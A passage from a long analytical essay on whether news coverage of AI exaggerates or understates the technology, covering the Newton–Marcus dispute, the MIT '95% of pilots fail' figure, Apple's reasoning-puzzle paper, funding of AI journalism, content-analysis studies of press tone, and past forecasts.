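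A hostile story doesn't necessarily underrate AI, since someone can know how good a chatbot is and still resent a data centre near their home. In a December 2025 newsletter for Fortune, Sharon Goldman described Silicon Valley's frustration with outsiders who don't appreciate how fast AI is improving. She replied that people want to know about jobs, costs and who benefits.

### Newton's two camps

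The technology journalist Casey Newton made a sharper version of the complaint the same month, in Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*. After a conference in Berkeley, he divided AI's critics into two camps: those outside the field, who mostly believed that AI "is fake and sucks", and those who worked on it, who mostly believed that it was "real and dangerous". Newton placed himself in the second camp. He pointed to ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users, technology companies' plans to spend a quarter of a trillion dollars on infrastructure the next year, and uses such as detecting tuberculosis from a patient's voice. He thought the outside critics were "staring at the floor of AI's current abilities" while engineers extended what it could do.

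Newton's main example was Gary Marcus, who had published questions that OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 got wrong. GPT-4 got them right. Marcus told Newton that developers had trained newer models on the published questions, and that the models often failed on slight variations.

Marcus answered at length in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*. He agreed that society should prepare now for more dangerous AI. But Newton had associated him with the views that superintelligence is unlikely to come soon, "if ever", and that language models will go the way of digital collectibles. Marcus said he expects AGI to come, though not soon, and had told Newton so by email the day before. Newton did concede that Marcus "doesn't say that AI is fake and sucks, exactly", but said his arguments are useful to people who do. Newton quoted none of those people, which made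 his dismissal of sceptics about as vague as the way some sceptics dismiss forecasters.

Marcus also complained that Newton had merged separate questions. Some of the achievements on Newton's list probably came from specialised systems, which say little about whether chatbots will become AGI. And a stupid system can be dangerous, for example if an army uses it to choose targets. The two men's answers look less opposed once the questions are separated:

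| Question | Newton | Marcus |
|---|---|---|
| Are language models useful? | Yes, to hundreds of millions of people | To some people, but they are "wildly overrated" |
| Will more data and computing power turn them into AGI? | Nobody knows | Very unlikely without new ideas |
| Will the investment pay off? | Probably | Probably not |
| Are they dangerous? | Yes, and increasingly so | Yes, already |

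Other critics also rejected the two camps. According to Willison (2024), the educator Benjamin Riley counted at least nine groups of sceptics in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*. Karpf argued in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate* that AI is real but the hype is manufactured.

Marcus was right about his own views, and right that solving a published question doesn't prove a general ability. Changing the details of an old question and asking it again can test that objection. But if the new models pass, the critic has to drop his claim that they have the weakness. Marcus wrote in 2024 that none of the weaknesses he had listed in 2020, including mathematical reasoning, had been "remotely robustly solved". That became hard to defend for mathematics in July 2025, when models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores on the problems of the 2025 International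 Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students.

### The disappointment over GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had compared using it to talking to a PhD-level expert. But the launch presentation included misdrawn charts, users missed an older model that OpenAI had withdrawn, and the software meant to send hard questions to a stronger version of GPT-5 broke down on the first day. Within a week, the New Yorker published an essay by Cal Newport titled "What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?"

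METR, a research group that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks the models can complete. It estimated that GPT-5 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours 17 minutes. For OpenAI's o3, released less than four months earlier, the estimate was about an hour and a half. The GPT-5 estimate was rough, with a plausible range of one to four and a half hours, but the increase from o3 implies a doubling in task length about every six months, close to METR's long-run trend.

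Both the disappointed users and METR could therefore be right. A model that handles tasks 50% longer than the last one could may not feel revolutionary, but three such steps in a year would more than triple the length of task a model can handle. Reporters who wrote that OpenAI had botched the launch and oversold the model were accurate, but those who concluded that progress was stalling had little evidence, and the models of 2026 proved them wrong.

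### The 95% of pilots that failed

Eleven days after GPT-5 came out, Fortune reported in the full headline of Estrada (2025), *MIT report*, that 95% of generative AI pilots at companies were failing. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) recorded similar headlines in Forbes and Inc. Technology shares fell that week. Kahn (2025), in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, thought traders had read only the headlines and were looking for a reason to sell.

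The 95% figure came from *The GenAI Divide*, a report by NANDA, a project at MIT's Media Lab. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, later went through its numbers. Of the organisations surveyed, 60% had looked into custom AI tools, 20% had piloted one and 5% had successfully put one to use. The 95% therefore included the 80% that had never run a pilot. Among those that had, a quarter succeeded. To count as a success, a project had to have a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit within six months, so one that broke even counted as a failure. The figure also left out ordinary chatbots, which staff at more than 90% of the companies regularly used for work.

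80,000 Hours encourages people to work on the dangers of AI, so it has reasons to want readers to take the technology seriously, but anyone can check the division. Wiblin also found that NANDA's report misdescribed its own graph in the same way. Reporters had copied the error, and many could not have checked it because readers had to request the report through an online form.

Fortune gave the sample as 150 interviews with leaders and a survey of 350 employees. Wiblin found 52 interviews and 153 survey responses in the report, and thinks the 5% probably represents two or three companies. If it was three out of 52, chance alone would allow a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 16%. Wiblin's corrected figure, a quarter of the companies with pilots, is also imprecise because it would mean about three successes among ten companies. The true success rate could be below a tenth or above a half.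 The headline was wrong, but the report's sample is too small to provide a precise figure to replace it.

In October 2025 Wharton Human-AI Research announced that three in four leaders it surveyed reported positive returns from generative AI. The survey covered more than 800 leaders, all at companies with over 1,000 employees, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Are Companies Using Gen AI in 2025*. Romero (2025), in *Why You Can't Trust Most AI Studies*, described how people shared the Wharton and NANDA results as proof of what they already believed. The two surveys don't conflict, because a tool that saves a little money is a success by Wharton's measure and a failure by NANDA's. Wharton was also asking executives to judge their own decisions. Many pilots do fail, and Kahn cites an S&P Global finding that companies had abandoned 42% of theirs.

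NANDA develops software for AI agents, and its report recommended agents that learn and remember as the remedy for the failures it described. Kahn saw no sign that NANDA had skewed the survey, while Wiblin found its interpretation strained. Either way, reporters on this story accepted the claims of people who were building AI products rather than scoffing at the industry. Gebru and Bender complain of this habit, but here it made AI look worse than it was.

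### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They tested reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, on four kinds of puzzle that could be made steadily harder. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models on easy puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Both kinds failed completely on the hardest puzzles, and the reasoning models wrote out less working as the puzzles approached that difficulty. Giving them the solution method didn't help.

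The Guardian's headline was "Advanced AI suffers 'complete accuracy collapse' in face of complex problems". The quoted phrase came from the researchers, but they tested four puzzles, and "complex problems" covers far more than that.

A model's score can also fall to almost zero on larger puzzles without any drop in its ability. A tower of n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five discs and 1,023 for ten, and one wrong move spoils the answer. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would solve the five-disc puzzle about 73% of the time, the seven-disc puzzle 28% of the time, and the ten-disc puzzle about once in 29,000 tries. This doesn't explain why the models Apple tested wrote less working, however.

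Alex Lawsen, who worked at the foundation Open Philanthropy, pointed out that some of the other puzzles were impossible, namely the river crossings with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three. He later said that his reply had begun as a joke and contained mistakes, but this point was correct. It explains only some of the models' failures, because they had already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves.

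In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, published in November 2025, Meyerson and colleagues had a language model solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They asked for one move at a time and chose each by a vote among repeated answers. The result shows that software built around an unreliable model can carry out a very long task, though not that a model would have found the strategy alone, since the researchers supplied it. Apple's results are still good evidence about how particular models perform without such help, but they never showed that AI in general can't handle complex problems.

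### The same mistakes in 2026

On 2 November 2026, Blake's *Enterprise GenAI Pilots Fail to Move P&L 95% of the Time* still repeated NANDA's figure, more than a year after Futuriom questioned it. The pilots used models from 2024.

The News International misreported a newer statistic in a similar way. Its headline, *Only 25% of enterprise AI pilots reach production, Deloitte finds* (2026), gives a share of pilots, but Deloitte, a consulting firm, had reported a share of organisations. A quarter of the leaders it surveyed said their organisations had moved at least 40% of their AI pilots into production. If every organisation ran the same number of pilots, the share reaching production could be anywhere from 10% to almost 55%, so the headline figure could be too high or too low.

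### When the doubters were right

Sceptical reporters have also been right. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing the problems, explained that "unsolved" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found the solutions in existing papers, which was useful but not what the announcement implied. Reporters who said so served their readers better than any who repeated the announcement.

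In *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, Marcus cites Cruise, General Motors' driverless-taxi company, as evidence against Newton's argument that heavy spending is a sign that the technology works. Marcus had warned in 2016 that driverless cars would keep meeting situations their makers hadn't foreseen. Cruise lost its permit to carry passengers without a driver in California in 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors closed the taxi business in December 2024 after investing about $9 billion. But Waymo, a rival, kept its driverless taxis running, so a reporter would have been wrong to take Cruise's failure as proof that driverless taxis were hopeless.

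### Who pays for reporting on AI

Besides giving advice, Hashim's employer, Tarbell, places journalists in newsrooms for nine months and pays them. Stipends for the 2026 fellowship are $60,000 to $80,000, or up to $110,000 for experienced people. Its fellows have worked at Time, Bloomberg, the Guardian and NBC News. Tarbell also gives grants of $1,000 to $20,000 for individual stories, according to *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting* (Roush, 2026). It publishes Transformer, which Hashim edits.

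Its largest donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which manages the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund have also given money. All three have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members think AI could destroy humanity.

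These donors became news themselves in late 2025. NBC News had reported that OpenAI was making legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. According to *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025), OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid for the reporting, not about the reporting itself. Tarbell was paying the story's author, and the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups in the story, was helping to fund Tarbell. NBC added a disclosure, which it should have printed from the start.

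The conservative Washington Examiner, in *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, charged more broadly that such money tilts coverage towards risk. It reviewed articles by Tarbell's 2025 fellows and found that safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics. But it did not compare them with articles by other reporters on the same beat, so it can't show that the money changed the coverage. Those reporters also write about deepfakes, chatbots and self-harm, and data centres' electricity use.

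Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, told Tani that there is "a strict firewall" between its funding and its fellows' work, and that Tarbell "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". People at several host newsrooms said their own editors supervise the fellows. Tani found the fellows' scoops newsworthy and noted that some were positive about AI or critical of Anthropic. He still thought editors should hesitate before accepting reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view.

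A firewall prevents donors from changing a story, but they can still influence who becomes a reporter and which subjects get money. Tarbell's 2025 call for applications described its ideal applicants as "concerned about the potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence", which is hard to reconcile with its assurance to the Examiner that it doesn't select for ideology. In its 2026 call, Tarbell instead seeks people who are "thinking deeply" about the technology's implications. The Future of Life Institute set aside $150,000 for reporting on "current & future harms from AI", according to its grant notice, *Tarbell* (2025). Even if every resulting story were accurate, readers would get more stories about harm than they otherwise would.

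The industry spends money on the media too. OpenAI and Microsoft put $10 million in cash and credits into a programme that helps newsrooms use AI, which ProPublica (2025) joined. In April 2026 OpenAI bought TBPN, a daily talk show about technology, for a reported "low hundreds of millions" (Semafor, *OpenAI's talk show acquisition points to the industry's image problem*, 2026). OpenAI promises TBPN editorial independence, but The Decoder reports that the show will serve the company's marketing and answer to its head of communications. By comparison, Tarbell's 16 fellows of 2025 cost at most $800,000 in stipends, at up to $50,000 each.

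## What studies of news coverage have measured

Media researchers count stories, which Lipton and Hashim did not do. They use a method called content analysis, in which they collect a large set of articles, sort each one by fixed rules and add up the results. They have published dozens of these studies about AI, and people on almost every side of the argument can find one that supports their position.

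### From search results to percentages

A search for "AI" returns many irrelevant articles, which a content analysis has to filter out. Piper and Pearman collected 48,201 articles from twelve news organisations, some of them false matches such as "Air India". They had a language model name the three central topics of each article, and kept the 8,924 in which AI was one of them. Xian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News*, had to remove articles that matched the name of Google's PaLM model only because they contained the word "palm". But a strict filter also drops articles that mention AI only in passing, such as a hospital story that mentions an AI tool in its ninth paragraph, and reporters may be least likely to check a claim that isn't the point of the story.

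Coders then answer the same questions about every article. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) used three graduate students as coders and 40 questions, such as whether an article mentioned benefits or costs of AI and whom it quoted. Several coders usually read some of the same articles so that researchers can check whether the answers depend on the coder.

The percentage of answers on which coders agree can be misleading. If two coders each label 90 of 100 articles positive and 10 negative, but never choose the same negative article, they agree on 80 articles. Two people assigning labels at random in the same proportions would agree on about 82. A statistic called Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by comparing the coders' disagreements with the number expected by chance. It equals 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random labeling, and these two coders would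 score about −0.1. If each had labeled half the articles positive and they had still agreed on 80, they would score 0.6. Researchers generally want at least 0.8, and the students who worked for Vicsek and colleagues mostly achieved it.

Fast and Horvitz had three paid online workers read each of more than 8,000 paragraphs from the New York Times. The workers agreed 70% of the time on whether a paragraph was optimistic or pessimistic. Fast and Horvitz counted a specific hope or fear as present if at least one of the three workers saw it. They tested this rule on paragraphs about military uses of AI and found that about a fifth of the paragraphs it picked out didn't express the fear. Requiring two workers to see it removed those mistakes but missed 41% of the real cases. Either rule is defensible, but they would give quite different estimates of how much worry the newspaper's coverage expressed.

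Software can classify far more articles than people can, but less reliably. Xian and colleagues used a program to rate the tone of 24,827 English-language articles about language models, published from January 2018 to November 2023. It rated 66% of them neutral and 28% positive, which leaves about 6% negative. But the program was trained on tweets, and it classified only about 74% of test tweets correctly. If it were equally accurate on news, it would mislabel about 260 of every 1,000 articles, more than four times as many as it labelled negative. The result therefore doesn't establish that only 6% of the coverage was negative.

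Another problem was that about an eighth of the sample came from PR Newswire and Business Wire, which distribute companies' press releases. One of the headlines was "Folloze AI, Powered by ChatGPT, adds Critical Layer of Buyer Engagement Insights". Companies predictably write positively about their own products. Xian and colleagues did notice that the group of American outlets containing these services was the most positive, and suggested press releases as a possible reason.

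Piper and Pearman used newer tools, asking two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, for the moral of each story and a few keywords that summed it up. People who checked a sample found GPT-4o's keywords at least moderately relevant for 96% of articles and Gemini's for 82%. The study therefore relied on two AI companies' products to assess how the press treats AI. Its main result also held when Piper and Pearman analysed each model's answers separately.

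### Sixty years of mostly good news

Most of the older studies found that press coverage of AI was optimistic. Fast and Horvitz found that optimistic articles about AI in the New York Times outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one between 1986 and 2016. The share of AI articles that raised the fear of losing control of AI more than tripled after the 1980s. But this fear appeared only 231 times in thirty years, or fewer than eight times a year on average, so the figures for the early years are based on only a few paragraphs.

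Garvey and Maskal (2020) tested the complaint that the news media are negative about AI. They ran an automated tone analysis on coverage from 1956 to 2018, by outlets including the New York Times, the Associated Press and Reuters, and found it mostly positive. Kelley, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, cite it as evidence against the complaint. Ryazanov and colleagues are more wary, because it is hard to see how tone programs of this kind calculate their scores. Still, two different methods gave the same answer, which counts against the view that the press of those years mainly wrote about killer robots. It counts less against Lipton, who also accused reporters of exaggerating what AI could do, because a positive article can still exaggerate.

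*An Industry-Led Debate*, a Reuters Institute study by Brennen and Nielsen, examined eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets in 2018. Nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, initiatives or announcements, and 33% of the sources came from industry, almost twice the share from universities. Right-leaning outlets wrote more about economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning outlets wrote more about ethics and discrimination.

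These are the figures people most often cite for the charge of deference. They would be stronger evidence if compared with figures for coverage of other industries. Companies make most AI products, just as they make most cars and phones, and a product launch is a normal reason to write an article. If 60% of articles about cars also begin with something a carmaker did, the British press treated AI like any other industry. That might still be a mistake, since few people expect next year's cars to transform schools and courts.

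A Canadian study reached similar conclusions. Nielsen reports that it found technology news was "techno-optimistic", covered AI more as business than as science, and included very few critical voices. Hernandes and Corsi (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News*, add that the Canadian research found that experts quoted by journalists tended to describe controversies in ways that favoured their own institutions.

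Brause and colleagues reviewed 30 published studies of AI news. Nielsen quotes their conclusion that most had found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". The studies overlap, which makes them weaker evidence than their number suggests. Ryazanov and colleagues point out that the New York Times was the dominant source of data in six of the most comprehensive studies in the field. Studies that rely on the same newspaper will tend to agree, whatever other newspapers publish.

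Individual reporters can also affect the results. Nguyen and Hekman studied 3,098 articles published over 11 years by the New York Times, the Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo, and found that the tone grew more critical. Cade Metz, one of the few reporters Lipton had credited with improving, wrote more than 200 of the articles, so if he became more sceptical, that alone would have made the coverage slightly more sceptical overall.

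### What changed after ChatGPT

Ryazanov and colleagues wanted to know what ordinary people read, so they left out paywalled newspapers and took 18 of the most visited free sites, including the BBC, CNN, Fox News and the Daily Mail. They collected articles from the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release. The tenfold rise in coverage mentioned earlier comes from their paper's summary, but their monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, a little over sixfold.

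A program tagged words in the articles by the kind of situation they describe. The word "warning", for example, describes a situation with a speaker and a subject. The share of articles with at least one danger-related tag rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and warning tags became about three times as common relative to other tags.

Two people then read 400 sentences that had danger tags, half from before the release and half from after. They judged whether AI was the source of the danger or the remedy, as when a bank uses it to catch thieves. One reader considered AI the source in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other in 31% and 67.5%. The sample included only sentences related to danger, so these percentages don't mean that two thirds of AI news was about danger.

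The increase is real, and it supports the charge of sensationalism better than the older studies do. But part of it came from fraud, cheating and similar abuses, which were legitimate news because in those months anyone with a web browser gained a free tool for writing scam emails and school essays. The other part is harder to defend, because people can't act on a warning about "the dangers of AI" as they can on one about forged invoices. Threats that the writer left vague or unspecified roughly doubled, from 13% of the sampled sentences to 28% by one reader's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's. Xian and colleagues mention an earlier study of five American newspapers, covering 2009 to 2018, in which discussions of AI's risks were more specific than discussions of its benefits.

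Sentences in which AI thinks, knows or speaks like a person fell from 3.2% of the total to 2.3% after ChatGPT's release, which goes against a complaint that Gebru and Bender made about the coverage of 2026. However, the count included only sentences that used the term "AI" in this way. It excluded sentences such as "ChatGPT told me it was lonely", which presumably became more common.

Piper and Pearman are unusual in having checked whether the press is negative about AI in particular or negative in general. They found North American outlets less negative about AI than about other subjects, but much more negative about AI than outlets in China, India and the Middle East. An estimated 33% of North American AI stories were negative, compared with 13% to 15% in the other three places. North American AI stories were also 15 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral, but the gap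 shrank to 5 points once Piper and Pearman allowed for the stories' general tone.

That last step is weaker than it looks, because if North American reporters were especially worried about AI, their AI stories would be more negative for that reason, and adjusting for negativity would hide some of the worry. The comparison with other subjects is better evidence, but every wording of the tone question that Piper and Pearman print is about how a story represents AI. If the models got the same question about stories on other subjects, it isn't clear what they were rating. The list of cautionary keywords is also broad. It includes "trust", "safety" and "transparency", so an article that praised a hospital's trustworthy new scanner could count as a warning.

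The alarm was not universal either. Hernandes and Corsi sorted by topic 3,560 articles that 13 Brazilian outlets published between July 2023 and February 2024. About two thirds were about the economy or products, and only about a quarter were about effects on society, such as deepfakes and elections. The largest topic, with 1,089 articles, was the use of AI at work, and another 632 articles covered new products and how to use them. *Framing Generative AI* (2026) also found that economic effects were among the most frequent subjects in AI coverage by the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal. So the business coverage that researchers found before ChatGPT continued after it.

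### Two studies that found less hype than expected

*Disappointment or hype?* is one of the few studies to look for hype directly. Vicsek and colleagues examined 208 articles from three American newspapers, published between July 2021 and June 2022, that mentioned AI in the title or first paragraph. They looked for grand promises, such as comparisons of AI with electricity or fire, and for "disappointment rhetoric", meaning claims that AI has fallen short of expectations. Most articles contained neither. Disappointment was more common than hype, and hype was often limited to a sentence or two linked to someone with a stake in the product.

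The newspapers were nevertheless more positive than negative overall. Benefits dominated in 46% of the articles and costs in 37%. That average conceals a large difference between the papers:

| Newspaper | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Post | 48 | 29% | 50% | 21% |
| New York Times | 60 | 38% | 43% | 18% |
| Wall Street Journal | 100 | 58% | 27% | 15% |

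Without the Wall Street Journal, costs would lead by 46% to 34%. The finding on whether these "elite media" were for or against AI therefore depends on one business newspaper, which makes up nearly half the sample because it published the most articles. The Journal's coverage was more favorable to AI, but it didn't use more hype than the other two, and it ran several articles attacking hype.

The most useful result links an article's emphasis on benefits to the sources it quotes. Vicsek and colleagues recorded whether the people quoted had a stake in the AI system under discussion. They counted university researchers who had built the system as having a stake, since researchers can favor their own inventions as much as companies do. Benefits dominated in 71% of articles that quoted only people with a stake, compared with 12% of articles that quoted nobody with a stake.

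An article's subject affects both whom the reporter quotes and how positive the article is, so a link between the two doesn't establish that interested sources make articles positive, though they may well do so. A reporter writing about a new tool will call its inventor and probably describe what the tool is for, while one writing about police misuse of face recognition will call a civil-liberties lawyer. These articles would differ in tone even if the reporters were equally critical. Comparing articles that quote different people about the same product would be a better test.

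Reporters also don't have to echo the people they quote. Among articles that quoted only people with a stake, 38% of those in the New York Times still focused mainly on costs, compared with 7% of those in the Wall Street Journal. Vicsek and colleagues read the negative articles closely and found that the journalists had supplied the criticism themselves. Someone who only counted quotations would have classified these articles as deferential.

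Some of the caution came from outside critics. One example of disappointment is a Washington Post article in which Gebru and Margaret Mitchell urged the media to stop falling for "seemingly magical AI systems". Their complaint that the press is too credulous was therefore counted as evidence that the press is cautious. The Post chose to print the article, but that gives little evidence of how the paper's own reporters handle press releases.

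This study also partly supports the view that the press underrates AI. More than half the articles (53%) mentioned technical shortcomings, and some described progress as gradual. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" hardly appeared, and writers who used them tended to criticise them as unrealistic, which is much what Hashim complained of two years later. Only five articles mentioned mass unemployment. The sample ends five months before ChatGPT's release, so the coverage had given readers little warning of what was coming. But many of the reported shortcomings were real at the time. IBM's Watson, for example, had failed to live up to its advertising, and another company's release of something better in 2022 didn't make an accurate 2021 article about Watson wrong.

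The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes research by João Magalhães and Rik Smit on AI coverage in the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. They concluded that the three newspapers had not simply amplified hype. Articles often presented AI as a struggle among governments, companies, experts and citizens, and compared it to nuclear weapons or climate change. The researchers found a recurring theme they call "open-ended technological inevitability", the idea that AI will certainly transform society, though nobody knows how.

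Magalhães still faults the journalists. He says that by treating AI as inevitable they "ended up serving the interests of Big Tech", and that they should have given more space to people who call for radical resistance. This is a subtler version of the charge of deference, because it applies even to hostile articles. A column that calls AI an unstoppable catastrophe still implies that resistance is pointless, which suits the companies.

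But this is a judgement about which voices deserve space. Someone who thinks resistance is hopeless or undesirable could accept everything Magalhães and Smit found and see no fault in the coverage. To prove that the newspapers misled anyone, a critic would have to show that AI's spread is less certain than the coverage implied. That is difficult because the claim that AI will somehow transform society is so vague that almost any outcome would fit it.

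### Why the answers differ

These studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because they measured different things. The New York Times is a good test because nearly all of them covered it. Fast and Horvitz found two or three optimistic articles for every pessimistic one, while Vicsek and colleagues found slightly more articles about costs than about benefits. The newspaper's coverage may have become more negative between 2016 and 2021, as Nguyen and Hekman's results suggest. But Fast and Horvitz asked their workers about attitudes to the future of AI, while most of the articles that Vicsek and colleagues studied were about the present. In Vicsek and colleagues' sample, articles that discussed the future tended to be more favourable, and among those that dealt only with the present, articles about costs outnumbered those about benefits by 48% to 39%. At least part of the difference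 between the two studies could therefore come from the focus on AI's future in one and its present in the other.

Findings also depend on how much of each article the researchers read. The study that found British headlines swinging wildly between promise and doom looked only at the headlines of 671 news items. Headlines have no room for caveats, which usually come further down. *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication* (2025), which examines science news in general, found talk of breakthroughs or novelty in 87% of positive news articles, but caution, uncertainty or limitations in almost all articles. Researchers could therefore call the same coverage hype or careful, depending on whether they counted only the breakthroughs or only the caveats.

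The choice of outlets has a similar effect. Ryazanov and colleagues excluded the newspapers that Vicsek and colleagues studied, and included tabloid sites. The Daily Mail would probably cover AI differently from the Wall Street Journal.

These figures support the charge that the press defers to the industry more than they support the rival charges, particularly before ChatGPT's release, when British coverage followed the industry's announcements and most studies elsewhere found a positive tone. The charge that reporters frighten people fits the months after the release better than any earlier period, but neither result shows that the press misrepresented AI.

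### Counting mistakes instead of moods

These methods don't capture whether a story is accurate. A coder would have recorded the story that 95% of corporate AI pilots fail as an article about costs, based on an MIT report, that didn't repeat the industry's enthusiasm. By the usual standards of these studies it was excellent journalism, but the headline figure was wrong. An article reporting GPT-5's improvement on METR's tests would have been coded as positive and dependent on technical sources, though it could have been entirely correct.

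To measure misrepresentation, researchers would have to compare the articles with what they describe. They would also have to look for both exaggeration and understatement. Kapoor and Narayanan's list of pitfalls mostly omits understatement.

A fairer study could work like this:

1. Draw articles at random from everything a set of outlets published about AI in a given year, including articles that mention it only in passing.
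2. Pick out each claim about what AI can do or what harm it may cause, and treat the headline separately from the text.
3. Find the original source, such as a research paper, a company's test results or a court filing.
4. Have two specialists who don't know which outlet published the claim mark it as too high, accurate or too low, given what anyone could have known on that date.
5. Come back a few years later and mark any predictions against what happened.

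If 30% of articles contained an error about progress, and 60% of those errors were exaggerations, the researchers would need around 200 errors, and so about 670 articles, to have about an 80% chance of telling this apart from an even split. That is far fewer than Piper and Pearman's 8,924, but marking each one would take much longer. If two specialists each spent two hours on every article, the marking alone would take nearly 2,700 hours. The 208 articles that Vicsek and colleagues used would contain only about 62 errors, too few to detect an imbalance of this size reliably.

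Choosing the specialists would be harder than paying them. Bender and Kokotajlo would probably mark many articles differently, and a panel of people who all think like one of them would produce a predictable result. A better study would pair a sceptic with a forecaster and publish the alpha for their agreement. The two should agree about whether an article gave the right number of test questions or described a survey correctly. If they agreed on little else, the study would at least show how much of the dispute over press coverage comes from disagreement about AI itself.

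Researchers should score a story's accuracy at the time of publication separately from whether its forecasts came true, because a reporter can correctly report the expectations of experts who turn out to be wrong.

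## Whether the forecasters or the doubters proved right

Some predictions about AI and some confident statements about what it could never do are now old enough to check, and both forecasters and doubters have made embarrassing mistakes.

### Cars and radiologists

In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's driverless-car project, told a TED audience that his eldest son would be old enough for a driving licence in four and a half years, and that his team meant to make sure he never needed one. The next year Ford promised to have a car without a steering wheel working in taxi fleets by 2021. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road within about a year. All three were wrong. Ford shut down its driverless-car venture in 2022, and Tesla began a small taxi service only in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat.

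But Waymo, which grew out of Urmson's project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix suburbs in October 2020. A 2015 prediction that people could hail a driverless car by 2020 was therefore right, while a prediction that teenagers would no longer learn to drive was badly wrong. The optimists were much better at predicting when the technology would first work than how fast it would spread.

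Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, made a similar mistake in November 2016. He told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. He added that it might take ten. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in radiology, according to Deena Mousa's article "AI isn't replacing radiologists". Hinton told the New York Times that year that he had been talking only about reading images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

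That defence is reasonable for the forecast but not for the advice. American radiologists train for about five years after medical school, so a freeze on training in 2016 would have started to reduce the supply of radiologists around 2021, when no software could do the whole job.

Musk's predictions about AI in general have also been too early. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, he predicted in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. He didn't define intelligence, but on any ordinary reading he was wrong. Gizmodo also quotes Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything "by 2026 or 2027", a deadline that is still a year away.

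### "Out of reach"

The doubters' worst mistakes were about deep learning. In 2017 François Chollet, who later created the ARC-AGI tests, published an essay called "The limitations of deep learning". He wrote that even with millions of descriptions of software products, each paired with the code engineers had written for it, nobody could train a deep learning model to read a description and produce the code. He thought anything that needed reasoning, such as programming or applying the scientific method, was out of reach for deep learning models "no matter how much data you throw at them". By 2025 people who couldn't program were getting working code from chatbots by describing the software they wanted.

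Chollet could reply that he meant a network that turns a description into code in a single step, whereas modern systems write out their reasoning, run the code and fix their mistakes. This is a fair technical point, but those systems still rely mainly on deep learning, and few readers in 2017 would have guessed that the limit he described would matter so little.

Claims about what a method can't do are risky because people keep finding new ways to use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an example. Language models were poor at adding large numbers but improved sharply once people prompted them to work step by step. One might have expected them to improve only gradually, as they grew. A researcher who tested the same model without that prompt would have measured its score correctly but underestimated what it could do.

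Jerome Pesenti, then head of AI at Facebook, told Wired in December 2019 that the cost of the biggest experiments was rising tenfold each year. He said one might already cost seven figures, but the cost could never reach nine or ten because nobody could afford that. Sam Altman said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, which is nine figures. Pesenti understood the technology well, but he underestimated how much investors would pay for it.

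Some doubters have admitted their mistakes, including the commenter who returned to Jessica Taylor's essay after six years. But that commenter still thought some boosters had argued badly and that "AGI" may have been the wrong word for what was coming. A critic can be right that a forecaster's reasons were poor even if the forecaster was right about the direction of the technology.

Forecasters who worry about AI have also been accused of expecting it too late. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, of the foundation Open Philanthropy, published an estimate with a median date for AGI about 30 years away. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* complains that this estimate and others like it were unsound and guided the foundation's spending. But nobody can score a median of 2050 yet. It may look foolish in 2026, but it would still prove closer than a rival forecast of 2028 if AGI arrived after 2039.

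### What AI researchers expect

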